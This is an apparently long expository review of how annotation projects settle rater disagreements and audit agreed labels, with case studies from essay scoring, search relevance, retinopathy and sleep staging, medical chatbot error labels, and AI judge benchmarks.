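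The rules differ much more in how many essays fail than in how well the teams agree. The share of essays that both teams failed ranges from 18% to 33% depending on the rule, so choosing a rule mostly means choosing how strict to be, which can't be decided by comparing reliability.

When Hill combined three essays per student, the teams disagreed about 8% to 9% of students under every rule, including never using a third scorer. Each student's total then rested on at least six scores instead of two. A company that only wants an average score for its chatbot also combines many scores, so it may gain more from labelling extra replies than from adjudicating disputed ones. A company that acts on each label separately, for instance by deleting the reply, can't rely on this averaging.

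### Discussion compared with averaging

Hill tested consistency between teams and had no independent standard for the right score. In 2005, Johnson, Penny and colleagues compared raters' scores with those of a separate committee of expert raters. *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment* (Lindhardsen, 2020) reports that scores reached by discussion and averages of the raters' independent scores matched the committee's about equally well for single overall scores and for style, conventions and sentence formation. Discussed scores came slightly closer on content and organisation, and the averages never correlated better with the committee's scores than the discussed scores did.

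These results give little reason to hold a meeting just to improve essay scores. Discussion may have helped most with content and organisation because those are the qualities where one rater can point out something the other missed, such as a paragraph that answers the question indirectly. As in the trials of rater training, these figures measure how closely the scores match those of experts, not how accurate they are.

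Johnson and colleagues also checked whether one rater dominated the other. The discussed scores agreed more often with one rater's first score, but the tendency wasn't statistically significant. Where it did occur, the discussed scores still correlated at 0.86 with the committee's.

Lindhardsen recorded ten pairs of Danish examiners as each pair settled the scores of 15 English essays. The two examiners' first scores differed on 80 of the 150 essays. The final score was midway between them in 15 cases and closer to one examiner's first score in the other 65. Many of these 65 concessions were unavoidable, because two examiners who gave an 8 and a 9, for example, couldn't award half a point.

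In the most uneven pair, one examiner prevailed nine times and the other once. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in a given pair about 2% of the time, so one such split among ten pairs could be a coincidence. Talking more didn't seem to help examiners prevail, since the more talkative examiner prevailed more often in only four of the ten pairs. The examiner who spoke the largest share of his pair's words, about two-thirds, conceded twice as often as he prevailed.

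In 95% of the cases where the final score differed from an examiner's own, the examiner considered the final score more accurate. Lindhardsen cautions that these examiners belong to a national corps that scores essays this way, so they may have wanted to defend the practice. They had also just agreed to the final scores, which gave them a reason to say they believed in them.

Forceful raters may also affect agreement before any dispute arises. The university in Szafran's study had a second panel. On the same five qualities, the average reliability of the original scores was 0.75 for this panel and 0.31 for the first. Members of the second panel recalled that some colleagues had explained their practice scores particularly forcefully during training. Szafran suspects that this led to a more productive discussion of the criteria. It could equally have led everyone to adopt those colleagues'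 standard.

### Search assessors and their referees

*On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment*, by Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov, describes an experiment at the Russian search company Yandex that compared discussion, ordinary referees and expert referees on one task. In the experiment, 98 people judged how relevant printed web pages were to search queries, on a six-grade scale. Volunteers provided the answer key by judging pages on subjects they knew well, such as table tennis or guitar.

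In the standard version, two assessors each judged a page alone and then met to compare judgments. If they couldn't agree, a referee heard both sides and made the final decision. The organisers chose the referee by finding the free assessor whose first judgments had most often matched those of their partners. The other groups each changed one feature of this procedure.

| Group | Accuracy of first judgments | Accuracy of final labels | Pages sent to a referee |
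|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 43.5% | 53.6% | 21% |
| Told only to maximise agreement | 45.3% | 49.0% | 6% |
| No discussion | 42.4% | 42.4% | – |
| Experienced assessors | 51.6% | 54.2% | 15% |
| Three assessors per page | 45.4% | 53.3% | 3% |
| Expert moderators as referees | 41.9% | 51.6% | 36% |

Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points in the standard version, but this gain combines the effects of discussion and the referee's decision. In the group without discussion, the organisers settled disagreements by choosing one of the two judgments at random, which can't raise accuracy on average. The experiment therefore shows that discussion with a referee is more accurate than choosing at random, but not that it is more accurate than adding a third independent judgment.

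Megorskaya and colleagues conclude that discussion also helps assessors learn, but their figures for first judgments offer little support for this. Assessors' first judgments matched their partner's 47.9% of the time in the standard group and 39.1% of the time in the group that never talked, a significant difference. But first judgments in the standard group were only about one point more accurate. Discussing earlier pages seems to have made assessors agree more without making their first judgments noticeably more accurate, though eight rounds may have been too few for much learning.

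The expert moderators were no better as referees than ordinary participants. Final accuracy rose by 9.6 points with expert moderators and 10.2 points with participants as referees. Assessors also took about 62% of their disagreements to the referee when it was an expert moderator, compared with about 40% when it was another participant. The researchers describe a shift from working out the answer together to asking someone who would explain it.

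The moderators had long experience of rating web pages but no special knowledge of table tennis or guitars, and knowing the subject helped in matching the answer key. Even a group of only experienced assessors got just about half of its first judgments right. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for moderators. The result is a good reason for a project to check what its "experts" are expert in, but it provides little evidence about referees who know the subject.

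In the group told only to maximise agreement, two of the 16 participants were secretly working with the researchers. They hinted to the others that the best strategy was for everyone to give the same judgment. Assessors in this group took few disputes to a referee, and discussion didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Some said afterwards they had tried to predict their partner's answer. A project that pays raters for reaching consensus can expect some of them to try to predict each other's answers too.

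### Eye photographs: majority against adjudication

Discussion helped more in grading photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, where one specialist can easily miss a sign and then recognise it when a colleague points it out. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and its early signs include microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of settling disagreements about these photographs. In the 2018 journal version, retina specialists adjudicated the photographs until they reached a consensus, which the researchers used to measure the errors of individual graders and of majority decisions.

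In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues summarize the study as finding that the adjudicated grades had substantially higher recall than a majority vote. Recall is the share of diseased eyes that a method identifies as diseased, so the vote missed cases that discussion found.

Specialists can find lesions through discussion that a majority vote would miss. Suppose each of three specialists has a 40% chance of noticing a faint microaneurysm, and they look independently. A majority will notice it only 35% of the time, but at least one of them will notice it 78% of the time. If whoever notices it can show it to the others, they will find more than twice as many of these microaneurysms by discussion as by majority vote. They must also be able to reject false alarms, such as a speck of dust on the lens, or discussion will just lead them to diagnose more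 disease, whether or not it is there.

Krause and colleagues treated the adjudicated grade as correct by definition, so a majority vote that differed from it always counted as wrong. The direction of the difference is still informative, because if adjudication replaced one arbitrary grade with another, we would expect it to lower grades about as often as it raised them.

The researchers also trained a model to grade the photographs. The specialists adjudicated only a small part of the data, which the researchers used to tune the model, choosing its settings by how well it performed on those photographs. This made the tuning more effective, and the resulting model performed about as well as individual US eye doctors. Schaekermann and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in a study of heart rhythms. A model trained on cardiologists' independent labels did better than individual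 cardiologists when tested against labels that a group had settled by discussion. A project that can't adjudicate everything could sensibly start with the items used for tuning and testing.

Specialists can adjudicate without meeting in person. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels adjudicated using an online tool, two of them with a rubric based on image features. The researchers compared each panel's grades with those from the in-person procedure, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The kappas were 0.948 and 0.943 without the rubric and 0.921 and 0.963 with it. The rubric reduced the number of rounds panels needed but did not consistently raise or lower agreement with the in-person grades.

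This is far better agreement between panels than any of the studies of grant review found. Specialists can point to visible signs on a photograph, such as a microaneurysm, which grant reviewers don't have when they judge whether a proposal is "excellent". The weighting also raises the kappas, because it penalises disagreements between neighbouring grades only lightly. Part of the agreement must come from photographs that were easy to grade, so the kappas don't show how much adjudication added.

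### Sleep stages: experts who settled everything

Schaekermann and colleagues studied sleep staging, in which technologists divide a recording of brain waves and other signals into 30-second periods and assign each to one of five stages, such as waking or light sleep. Three certified technologists independently labelled 1,920 periods and disagreed on 29% of them. The researchers chose 30 of the disputed periods for the technologists to discuss in person, with no time limit and the option to declare a period irresolvable.

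They never did so, and reached a unanimous decision on all 30. These decisions often differed from the majority vote of their first labels (kappa 0.54), so replacing discussion with a majority vote would have changed many of the labels.

One technologist's first labels had a kappa of 0.02 with the group's decisions on these 30 periods, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the other two. Across the whole dataset, this technologist had agreed with the other two about as well as those two agreed with each other. Perhaps this technologist had made mistakes on the difficult periods and recognised them, or perhaps the other two were more persuasive. The study had no answer key to distinguish these explanations.

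Some causes of disagreement were easy to fix. The technologists had set their screens to different vertical scales, so the same wave looked larger to one than to another. Some had reviewed a recording more than once and had learned that patient's patterns. In three cases, settling one period also settled a later one, because the evidence for a stage sometimes appears only at the start of that stage.

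Other disputed periods contained more than one stage, and the technologists had to decide which was dominant. Schaekermann and colleagues point out that parts of the brain can change state at different times and that a transition can take minutes, so a 30-second period may not have a single correct label. A group can always agree on a label for such a period, but agreeing doesn't make the period less ambiguous.

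Other research suggests that this ambiguity is widespread, although estimates vary. *Polysomnography in Transition* cites a meta-analysis that found an overall kappa of 0.76 between scorers, but only 0.24 for N1, the lightest stage of sleep. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, three experts agreed much more closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.932. But in one dataset described in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, 12 experts scored the same recordings and were unanimous on only 32% of periods. That study recommends recording a probability for each stage instead of a single label. A period that is 60% one stage and 40% another then needs no tie-breaking rule, as long as the people using the labels can work with probabilities.

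### When an expert should outrank a majority

Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. When they split two to one, two opposing votes cancel, so the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single rater. An expert who is right more than 70% of the time should therefore overrule that majority. If all three agree, they are right with probability 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or 93%, so an expert who is right 80% of the time should not overrule them. The Dawid–Skene model weights votes in the same way, using estimated accuracies.

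The calculation changes if the majority shares a misconception. In the earlier example of polite but dangerous replies, each rater was right only 40% of the time. When three such raters agree on one of these replies, they are right only 23% of the time, even if their errors are otherwise independent. A pharmacist who knows about the decongestant should overrule them, even if thirty raters agree.

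The pharmacist can usually also give a reason, which the raters can check to help catch the pharmacist's mistakes. The project can then add the reason to its guidelines, so one expert decision settles many later items.

There is less reason to let an expert break ties when seniority is their only qualification. The reviewers in the grant studies were experts too, yet their individual scores were unreliable. If the expert's scores are as noisy as the two raters', averaging all three is better than replacing the first two with the expert's, which discards information. The project should test the expert on the kind of item raters dispute, because someone who excels on ordinary items may do no better than anyone else on the hard ones.

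Expertise about facts also doesn't settle questions of value, such as whether a small risk makes the reply about the cold remedy "harmful". If the company has a policy on this, the person who interprets it can decide. If the company wants to know what its users think, the pharmacist's view counts as one vote, and replacing a split among the raters with that view would hide what the company was trying to measure.

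### Items that nobody disputes

Every rule discussed so far applies only after raters disagree. If two raters are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, they disagree on 32% of items, agree correctly on 64% and make the same mistake on 4%. An infallible tie-breaker would raise accuracy to 96% but would never see the remaining errors, because the raters agreed on those items. If the raters share a misconception, they will make the same mistake more often, and fewer of their errors will show up as disagreements.

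Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, studied a test of spoken English that used a third rater to settle disagreements. The procedure caught obvious conflicts but often missed other anomalous ratings. They suggest also using a statistical model to find candidates with unlikely patterns of scores, and having an expert review those scores before the results go out.

The problem is worse when researchers use the agreed labels to test one of the raters. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the human graders in a national screening programme. When the algorithm and the grader gave a photograph the same severity grade and nobody had adjudicated it, the researchers used that grade as the reference standard. If the shared grade was wrong, it still counted as correct for both.

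Many projects don't check most items for disagreement. American states typically have a second rater score only 10% to 20% of written test answers, as Palermo notes in *The Quest for Consistency*. If a state then resolves the disagreements, students whose answers were in that sample get a chance at a corrected score that other students don't. Palermo recommends resolving disagreements either on all answers or on none, and checking raters with answers that experts have already scored.

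A labelling project that can't review every item can send its adjudicator a random sample of agreed items mixed in with the disputed ones, without revealing which are which. If the adjudicator overturns many of the agreed labels, the raters probably share a mistake or the adjudicator is applying a different standard. The adjudicator's reasons for overturning them should help distinguish the two.

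## Audits of finished labels in AI datasets

Most AI projects stop checking a label once their raters agree on it. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of conversations that might lead an AI tutor to harm a student's learning. Its three rounds of human checks had Fleiss' kappas of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.69, and after adjudication 91.3% of items had consistent final labels. The 91.3% reflects how many disputes the team settled, but a label that everyone got wrong would still count as consistent.

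In an audit, someone judges items again after a project has finished labeling them, including items on which all the raters agreed. If both raters of the cold-remedy reply had marked it "fine" because of its polite tone, an auditor who read the leaflet could still find the decongestant.

### Choosing which labels to reopen

The most thorough audits check every item. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes how seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years inspecting all 400,000 scans in RVL-CDIP, a dataset of documents sorted into categories. Some documents were in the wrong category, some fitted no category, and some fitted several. Relabeling can fix only the first group.

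The volunteers also worked through batches that each came from a single category, and they knew which label they were checking. This may have made them more willing to accept doubtful labels.

Checking 400,000 labels at an hour each would take 200 working years, so an audit of deliberated labels usually has to rely on a sample. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes one such audit, of a benchmark that tests AI agents on software vulnerabilities. Language models had checked its tasks for inconsistent materials in two rounds, which agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers then judged 90 of these tasks, two working independently on each, without seeing the models' labels. Whenever a review conflicted with the existing label, the authors re-examined the task.

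They changed two labels, both among the 25 tasks they had sampled from a group of 149. If the whole group has the same error rate, about 12 of its labels are wrong, or 0.85% of the 1,400. The other groups may contain errors that the sample missed.

Many audits look only at items on which a model contradicts the published answer. This finds errors quickly, but the error rate among those items doesn't apply to the rest. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the company's own benchmark of 500 programming problems. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI later re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark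 was flawed even if every problem outside the audit was sound.

Agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every usable answer was the same and contradicted the key. The paper calls these questions only "candidates" for correction, because the models often share mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of items.

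### Medical errors that most raters missed

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) examined labels for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They divided each answer into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers then marked the sections that contained errors. At least two people rated each of 1,741 sections that made a factual claim. The raters agreed unanimously on 77% of these sections, but only six of the unanimous labels were "error".

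The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no rater had marked. They sent these to adjudicators, along with the 402 sections on which raters had disagreed and 43 others. In 35 of the 43, the researchers had prompted a chatbot to insert a mistake, but neither the raters nor GPT-5 had found one.

General practitioners judged the sections mainly from their own knowledge, and fact-checkers looked for published evidence. The practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers found errors in 596.

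The table shows how the choice of reference changes the scores of an individual first-pass rater and of GPT-5. Precision is the share of flagged sections that are marked as errors in the reference, and recall is the share of sections marked as errors in the reference that the rater or model flagged.

| Reference labels | Rater's precision | Rater's recall | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
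| Only sections on which raters agreed | 100% | 100% | 2% | 83% |
| With practitioners' adjudications | 87% | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' adjudications | 75% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Raters score perfectly against the agreed labels by definition. GPT-5 looks useless against them because they mark only six errors, so nearly everything it flags counts as a false alarm. A company that relied on those labels might have rejected a detector that found far more errors than its raters did.

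GPT-5's 90% is probably somewhat inflated, because the model had helped choose the sections and the adjudicators read its comments. Cecil and Freedman therefore ran GPT-5 and a Gemini model nine more times each, without adjudicating the new results. Median precision fell to 81–83%, and recall was 59–74%, still far above an individual rater's. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors, because the reference counts an unadjudicated section as correct if the raters had agreed that it was.

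Among the first-pass raters, medical professionals found 12% of the errors listed in the practitioners' reference, students found 22%, and AI researchers found 37%. Students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, whereas professionals could rely on memory. The groups rated different sections, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that looking things up matters more than credentials for this task.

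Raters' overall ratings were also a poor guide to errors. Even when every section of a short answer contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate."

### What the adjudicators saw first

The practitioners' verdicts weren't independent of the earlier labels. They first judged each section knowing that some reviewers had noticed problems with it. If they found no error or said they needed to do research, they read the reviewers' comments and judged the section again. About 65% of their first judgments were "error", and another 20% became "error" after they read the comments.

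The question at this point included an instruction to assume that the comments were correct, so a practitioner could record an error without believing the comment. Practitioners could also go back and change their first answers, so the comments may have influenced some of the original 65% too.

Sometimes a comment supplies a fact that the practitioner had overlooked. One chatbot answer listed ulcerative colitis among the causes of greasy stools. A practitioner initially saw no error, then read GPT-5's comment that the disease affects the colon and doesn't usually cause this symptom. The practitioner agreed, explaining that the body absorbs fat higher up in the gut. Someone with medical knowledge can check that reason, but we can't tell from the share of changed labels how often practitioners were persuaded by such reasons and how often they deferred to the model.

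Even so, anchoring on the comments can't explain most of the omissions. Errors recorded only after the comments make up roughly a quarter of the errors the practitioners recorded. Discarding all of them raises an individual rater's recall from 21% to at most about 27%.

The definition of an error also became broader. Under the guidelines, first-pass raters didn't need to verify references, but the practitioners' instructions listed nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error. A rater could therefore "miss" an error by following the guidelines. Adjudicators also sometimes counted missing information as an error, although it wasn't among the first-pass categories. Of the sections where practitioners found errors, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. Many sections had several kinds of comment, so these figures don't show how many errors depended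 on the broader definition.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. The researchers didn't send about 920 sections in each reference to an adjudicator, because neither the raters nor GPT-5 had given them a reason to. If those sections contain errors, the raters' true recall is even lower.

Cecil and Freedman found similar omissions in MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers. Practitioners found errors in 51 of 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the dataset treated as correct. They found no error in 27 of 59 sections that the dataset marked as errors but GPT-5 had not flagged. A broader definition of error might explain some of the 51 additions, but not the 27 rejections.

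### When two adjudicators judge the same section

Projects usually treat an adjudicator's decision as final, so they don't learn whether another adjudicator would have decided the same way. Cecil and Freedman had two practitioners judge 114 of the sections. The practitioners agreed on 81%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.27.

Alpha is low partly because nearly all the labels were "error", which makes chance agreement high. But the practitioners also rarely agreed on which sections were correct. They gave 26 "no error" labels in total, and only four of those were for sections that the other practitioner also labeled "no error".

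Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, and the published counts imply an alpha of about 0.15. Practitioners agreed with fact-checkers 73% of the time, with a cross-replication reliability of 0.18, so the choice of adjudicator made a substantial difference.

One disagreement was over an answer saying that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker searched the websites of major clinics, found no mention of this and labeled the claim a fabrication. A practitioner said it was a possible complication for some people. The fact-checker had treated missing evidence as evidence of an error, which is reasonable when checking whether a journal article exists but riskier when checking an uncommon symptom.

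These figures come only from sections that someone had reason to suspect. Adjudicators might agree much more on a random sample, where many sections would be plainly correct.

### Agreed labels in an Arabic dataset

In *Beyond the Keyword*, Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026) reviewed every label in a dataset of 1,000 Arabic social media posts containing the word *qalaq* (anxiety or worry). Two raters sorted the posts into six categories, including personal emotion, political concern, humour and "not interpretable". They agreed on 511 posts, with a kappa of 0.38. One author then proposed a final label for every post, a second author checked the proposals, and they settled any differences by consensus.

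The review changed 120 of the 511 agreed labels, or 23.5%. Both raters had marked 96 of those 120 posts "not interpretable", a category that also covered advertisements and other readable posts that didn't fit elsewhere. The guidelines mentioned news reports under this category but put concern about political events under political concern. The reviewers moved 57 of the 96 posts to political concern. In the other five categories, they changed 24 of 322 agreed labels, or about 7%. Much of the problem therefore seems to have come from guidelines that let two raters make the same questionable choice.

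In 80 of the 489 disputes, the review also produced a final label that neither rater had chosen. A third rater who had to choose between the first two labels could not have given these answers.

The new labels may still reflect the judgment of the author who proposed them. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers could have anchored on the proposed labels or gradually changed how they applied the rules. As a check, another annotator labelled 200 random posts without seeing any earlier labels, and matched the final labels on only 60.5% of them (kappa 0.52).

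On posts whose reference labels came from the original agreements, the new annotator disagreed with 26 of 106 labels (24.5%), almost the same as the 23.5% of agreed labels that the review had changed. Another full review might therefore change as many labels again. The 23.5% measures how much one review changed, not how many of the original labels were wrong.

A more useful test would have new annotators label the posts whose agreed labels the review had changed, to see whether they chose the old label or the new one. A random sample of 200 would include about 24 such posts, too few for a precise answer, but a project could send all 120 changed posts to several annotators who hadn't seen either label.

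Reviewing the agreed posts also raised the measured accuracy of a language model, Fanar-C-2-27B, from 73.1% to 79.8%. The model's answers were the same, but more of them matched the revised labels, so 67 fewer counted as errors.

This is not fully independent support for the new labels, even though the reviewers hadn't seen the model's answers. The model's prompt contained the same category definitions and a rule against using "not interpretable" for readable posts. The prompt and the review both moved labels out of that category, so some of the improvement was likely whether or not the new labels were better.

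Audits don't always change agreed labels this much. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset for online shopping, two annotators separately checked 400 labels. Where the dataset's automatic labelling and a panel of 21 language models had agreed, one annotator overturned 3.0% of the labels and the other 1.2%. "Unknown" was the panel's least reliable majority label, with 5.0% overturned. Like "not interpretable" in the Arabic posts, this label for items that don't fit elsewhere seems to need particular attention.

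### Re-judging three benchmarks for AI judges

Errors in reference labels can change which model appears better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares JEV, a cheap AI judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, with OpenAI's more expensive GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks. In RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two replies. JudgeBench contains harder comparisons about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and in HaluEval, it decides whether supplied evidence supports an answer.

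To check the published labels, the team took a subset of 990 items and found 163 on which at least one of the two models contradicted the label. A team member judged these again, along with 20 items on which both models had matched the label, without seeing the published labels or the models' answers. The team randomised the order of paired replies. Claude Fable 5.1 also judged every item, and when it disagreed with the team member, one of the authors made the final decision.

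Both models contradicted HaluEval's published labels on 26 items, and the audit found the labels wrong on 24 of them. In 23 cases, the benchmark labeled an answer unsupported when the supplied evidence did support it.

The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the researchers replaced published labels that the audit clearly contradicted. The original RewardBench figures are calculated from the published counts.

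| Benchmark | Items | JEV, before | JEV, after | GPT-6, before | GPT-6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 400 | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| HaluEval | 240 | 87.5% | 95.8% | 86.7% | 98.3% |

On HaluEval, JEV went from slightly ahead of GPT-6 to 2.5 points behind after the audit. On JudgeBench, the audit confirmed a large gap already visible in the published labels. Of the 69 JudgeBench items where the models disagreed, the audit found GPT-6 correct on 57, JEV correct on one, and no clear answer on the other 11.

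The audit's design made higher scores likely. The auditors checked every item on which either model had been marked wrong, but only 20 of the 827 on which both had been marked right. Correcting the label on any of the unchecked items would have lowered both models' scores. The auditors agreed with the label on 18 of the 20 and reached no clear answer on the other two, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of several percent.

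The auditors also had trouble agreeing on RewardBench, where Cohen's kappa between the team member and Claude was only 0.29, compared with 0.81 on HaluEval and 0.74 on JudgeBench. We would expect this if people can check an answer against evidence more easily than they can decide which of two replies is better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used a language model instead of a planned second human auditor, and that the final adjudicator was one of the authors.

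Conclusions about how models differ can also depend on the reference. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when AI agents should ask for permission before acting. Under a strict automatic scoring rule, models' rankings on two measures had a correlation of −0.76. Correcting the scores with a human reviewer's labels weakened the correlation to −0.21 with one reviewer and −0.39 with the other. With only 14 to 18 reviewed actions per model, neither corrected figure is precise, but the strong correlation appeared only under the automatic rule.

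### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor who rejects a label may be wrong. Suppose 95% of the agreed labels in a yes-or-no dataset are right, and an auditor is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of those in the labels. The auditor will correctly reject 4.5% of the labels (0.05 × 0.90) and wrongly reject 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10). About two-thirds of the rejections are therefore mistakes, and accepting them all lowers the dataset's accuracy from 95% to 90%.

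If the project changes a label only when two such auditors independently reject it, it will correctly change 4.05% of labels and wrongly change 0.95%, raising accuracy to about 98%. The gain would be smaller if both auditors had read the same misleading comment.

Published agreement figures give a rough idea of how many labels an auditor would reject through ordinary disagreement. Experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* agreed on 71% of comparisons, so we would expect a second expert to reject about 29% of the first's verdicts even if both worked carefully. On the factual criteria in *MKA*, people agreed 99.8% of the time, so a rejected label there would be much stronger evidence of a mistake.

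Auditors can also check their work against sources outside the project. In *SALUS* (2026), two annotators looked for errors in a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. They agreed on 86% of 298 tasks, with a kappa of about 0.73, and two professors settled the rest. For one set of tasks, the team then compared its decisions with lists of errors reported by other groups, and re-examined every conflict. An outside list can reveal a mistake that all the auditors made, unless the people who compiled it made the same one.

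A project could measure anchoring directly by assigning auditors at random to see either the item alone or the item with its earlier label and comments. It could also attach plausible but false comments to items with known answers. If auditors accepted many of the false comments, the project would have reason to distrust labels that changed after people read real comments. Withholding comments altogether would lose useful information, as in the case of ulcerative colitis. It would be better for auditors to record a judgment they can't later edit, then read the comments and record a second judgment with their reasons.

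## Judgments with no answer key: tests of stability and endorsement

The two raters of the cold-remedy reply may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend the remedy without a warning. Labels for how offensive a joke is or how worthwhile a research proposal is also often depend on values.

Raters can still reach a consensus on such questions, but the only standard for it is their reflective conclusion.

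### Positions that survive counter-arguments

*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) defines a stable conclusion for one person facing a decision. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which someone revises their opinions until new arguments no longer change them.

The definitions use two relations. An argument supports a position if the person thinks they should accept the position whenever the argument holds. One argument trumps another if the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. People may change their minds about either relation with their mood, or as they hear and forget other arguments. Cailloux and Meinard call each such state of mind a perspective.

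- An argument is **decisive** if no argument trumps it from any perspective the person could take.
- A position is **justifiable** if at least one decisive argument supports it.
- A position is **untenable** if every argument for it meets a decisive argument that trumps it from every perspective.
- The person's **deliberated judgment** is the set of all positions that are justifiable for them.

Suppose a rater calls the cold-remedy reply acceptable because the risk is small and adults can decide for themselves. Someone objects that the user can't weigh a risk the reply doesn't mention. The label is untenable if the rater always accepts this objection, no counterargument answers it, and every other reason for "acceptable" fails in the same way.

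The label "unacceptable" might pass the test. Suppose the rater's reason is that the reply should have included a warning, and the counter-argument is that people ignore warnings when chatbots warn them about everything. The rater answers that this warning would go only to people with high blood pressure. The rater can then add that answer to the original reason, and if nothing trumps the expanded reason, the label is justifiable.

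Both verdicts depend on the rater's own standards. Another rater, who thinks adults should look up the risks themselves, might never accept the first objection, so "acceptable" could be justifiable for them. Two incompatible positions can even be justifiable for the same person, as in Cailloux and Meinard's example of someone who equally trusts two weather forecasts when one predicts rain and the other doesn't.

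### What can be tested, and for whom

Nobody can observe a deliberated judgment directly, because that would mean questioning the person from every perspective they could take. An analyst can ask only whether, at this moment, the person thinks one argument trumps another. Cailloux and Meinard therefore propose testing a model of the person's judgment, which lists the positions it expects them to hold along with arguments and replies. The model passes if it meets three conditions:

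1. The person agrees that the model's arguments support the positions it lists.
2. Whenever the person thinks a counter-argument trumps one of those arguments, the model has a reply that they agree trumps the counter-argument.
3. For each argument in favour of a position the model rejects, it has a counter-argument that the person agrees trumps it.

Cailloux and Meinard prove that, under certain assumptions, any model that passes identifies exactly the person's justifiable positions. One assumption is that people change their minds about whether an argument trumps another only if some further argument trumps the first. Another rules out endless chains of counter-arguments. They call these assumptions "quite heroic" and prove a second version of the result in which the assumptions apply only to a limited set of arguments that covers the topic.

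In practice, it is hard to know whether a set covers the topic. One new objection that the model can't answer would refute the model, and passing every test so far doesn't rule one out. Cailloux and Meinard leave trials with real decision-makers to later work, so their account shows what to test but gives no evidence about how often labels would pass.

It also concerns one person, while a consensus label belongs to several. The label can match everyone's reflective conclusion only if it is justifiable for each member. If it isn't justifiable for one of them, that person agreed for some other reason, such as wanting to finish the discussion. Even if it is justifiable for everyone, another label might be too, and separate panels could reach different conclusions without anyone reasoning badly.

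When people would still disagree after reflection, the project has to decide whose conclusions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) points out that training on majority votes makes this decision implicitly, by overriding minority groups. In its method, developers specify a jury whose views the model should follow. For the cold-remedy reply, a company could choose a jury of people who have high blood pressure, of doctors, or of a cross-section of users. Naming the jury lets other people criticise the choice, but doesn't show which choice is right.

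Cailloux and Meinard's definitions suggest three checks that don't need an answer key. A rater whose label rests on a decisive argument should give the same label again later, when alone and in a different mood. They should also keep it after hearing counter-arguments and the replies to them. If a group chose the label, each member should also endorse it in private.

### Asking the same rater again

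Repeated labels can help separate raters' passing errors from their lasting differences of opinion. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled an item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers. On a yes-or-no question, let f be the probability that a given label differs from the primary one. Two labels from the same rater differ when exactly one of them is a flip, so the rate of self-disagreement is

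r = 2f(1 − f),

which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

One of their datasets has 1.8 million online comments that crowd workers labelled as toxic or not, including about 100,000 repeated labels. In one group of fairly contested comments, workers contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f was about 18%. If six of ten workers call such a comment toxic, some workers on each side have probably flipped. Correcting for this raises the estimated majority from 60% to about 65%, which still leaves a sizeable minority.

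The same formula gives a check for any project. If two raters have the same primary label on every item and flip from it independently at the same rate, they will disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with themselves. Raters who contradict themselves on 10% of items and each other on 30% must therefore have different primary labels on some items.

Gordon and colleagues then asked how well an ideal classifier could do if it always predicted the majority label. The table shows how often it would match individual raters, before and after correcting for flips.

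| Task | Match with labels as given | Match with estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of words | 98.7% | 99.7% |

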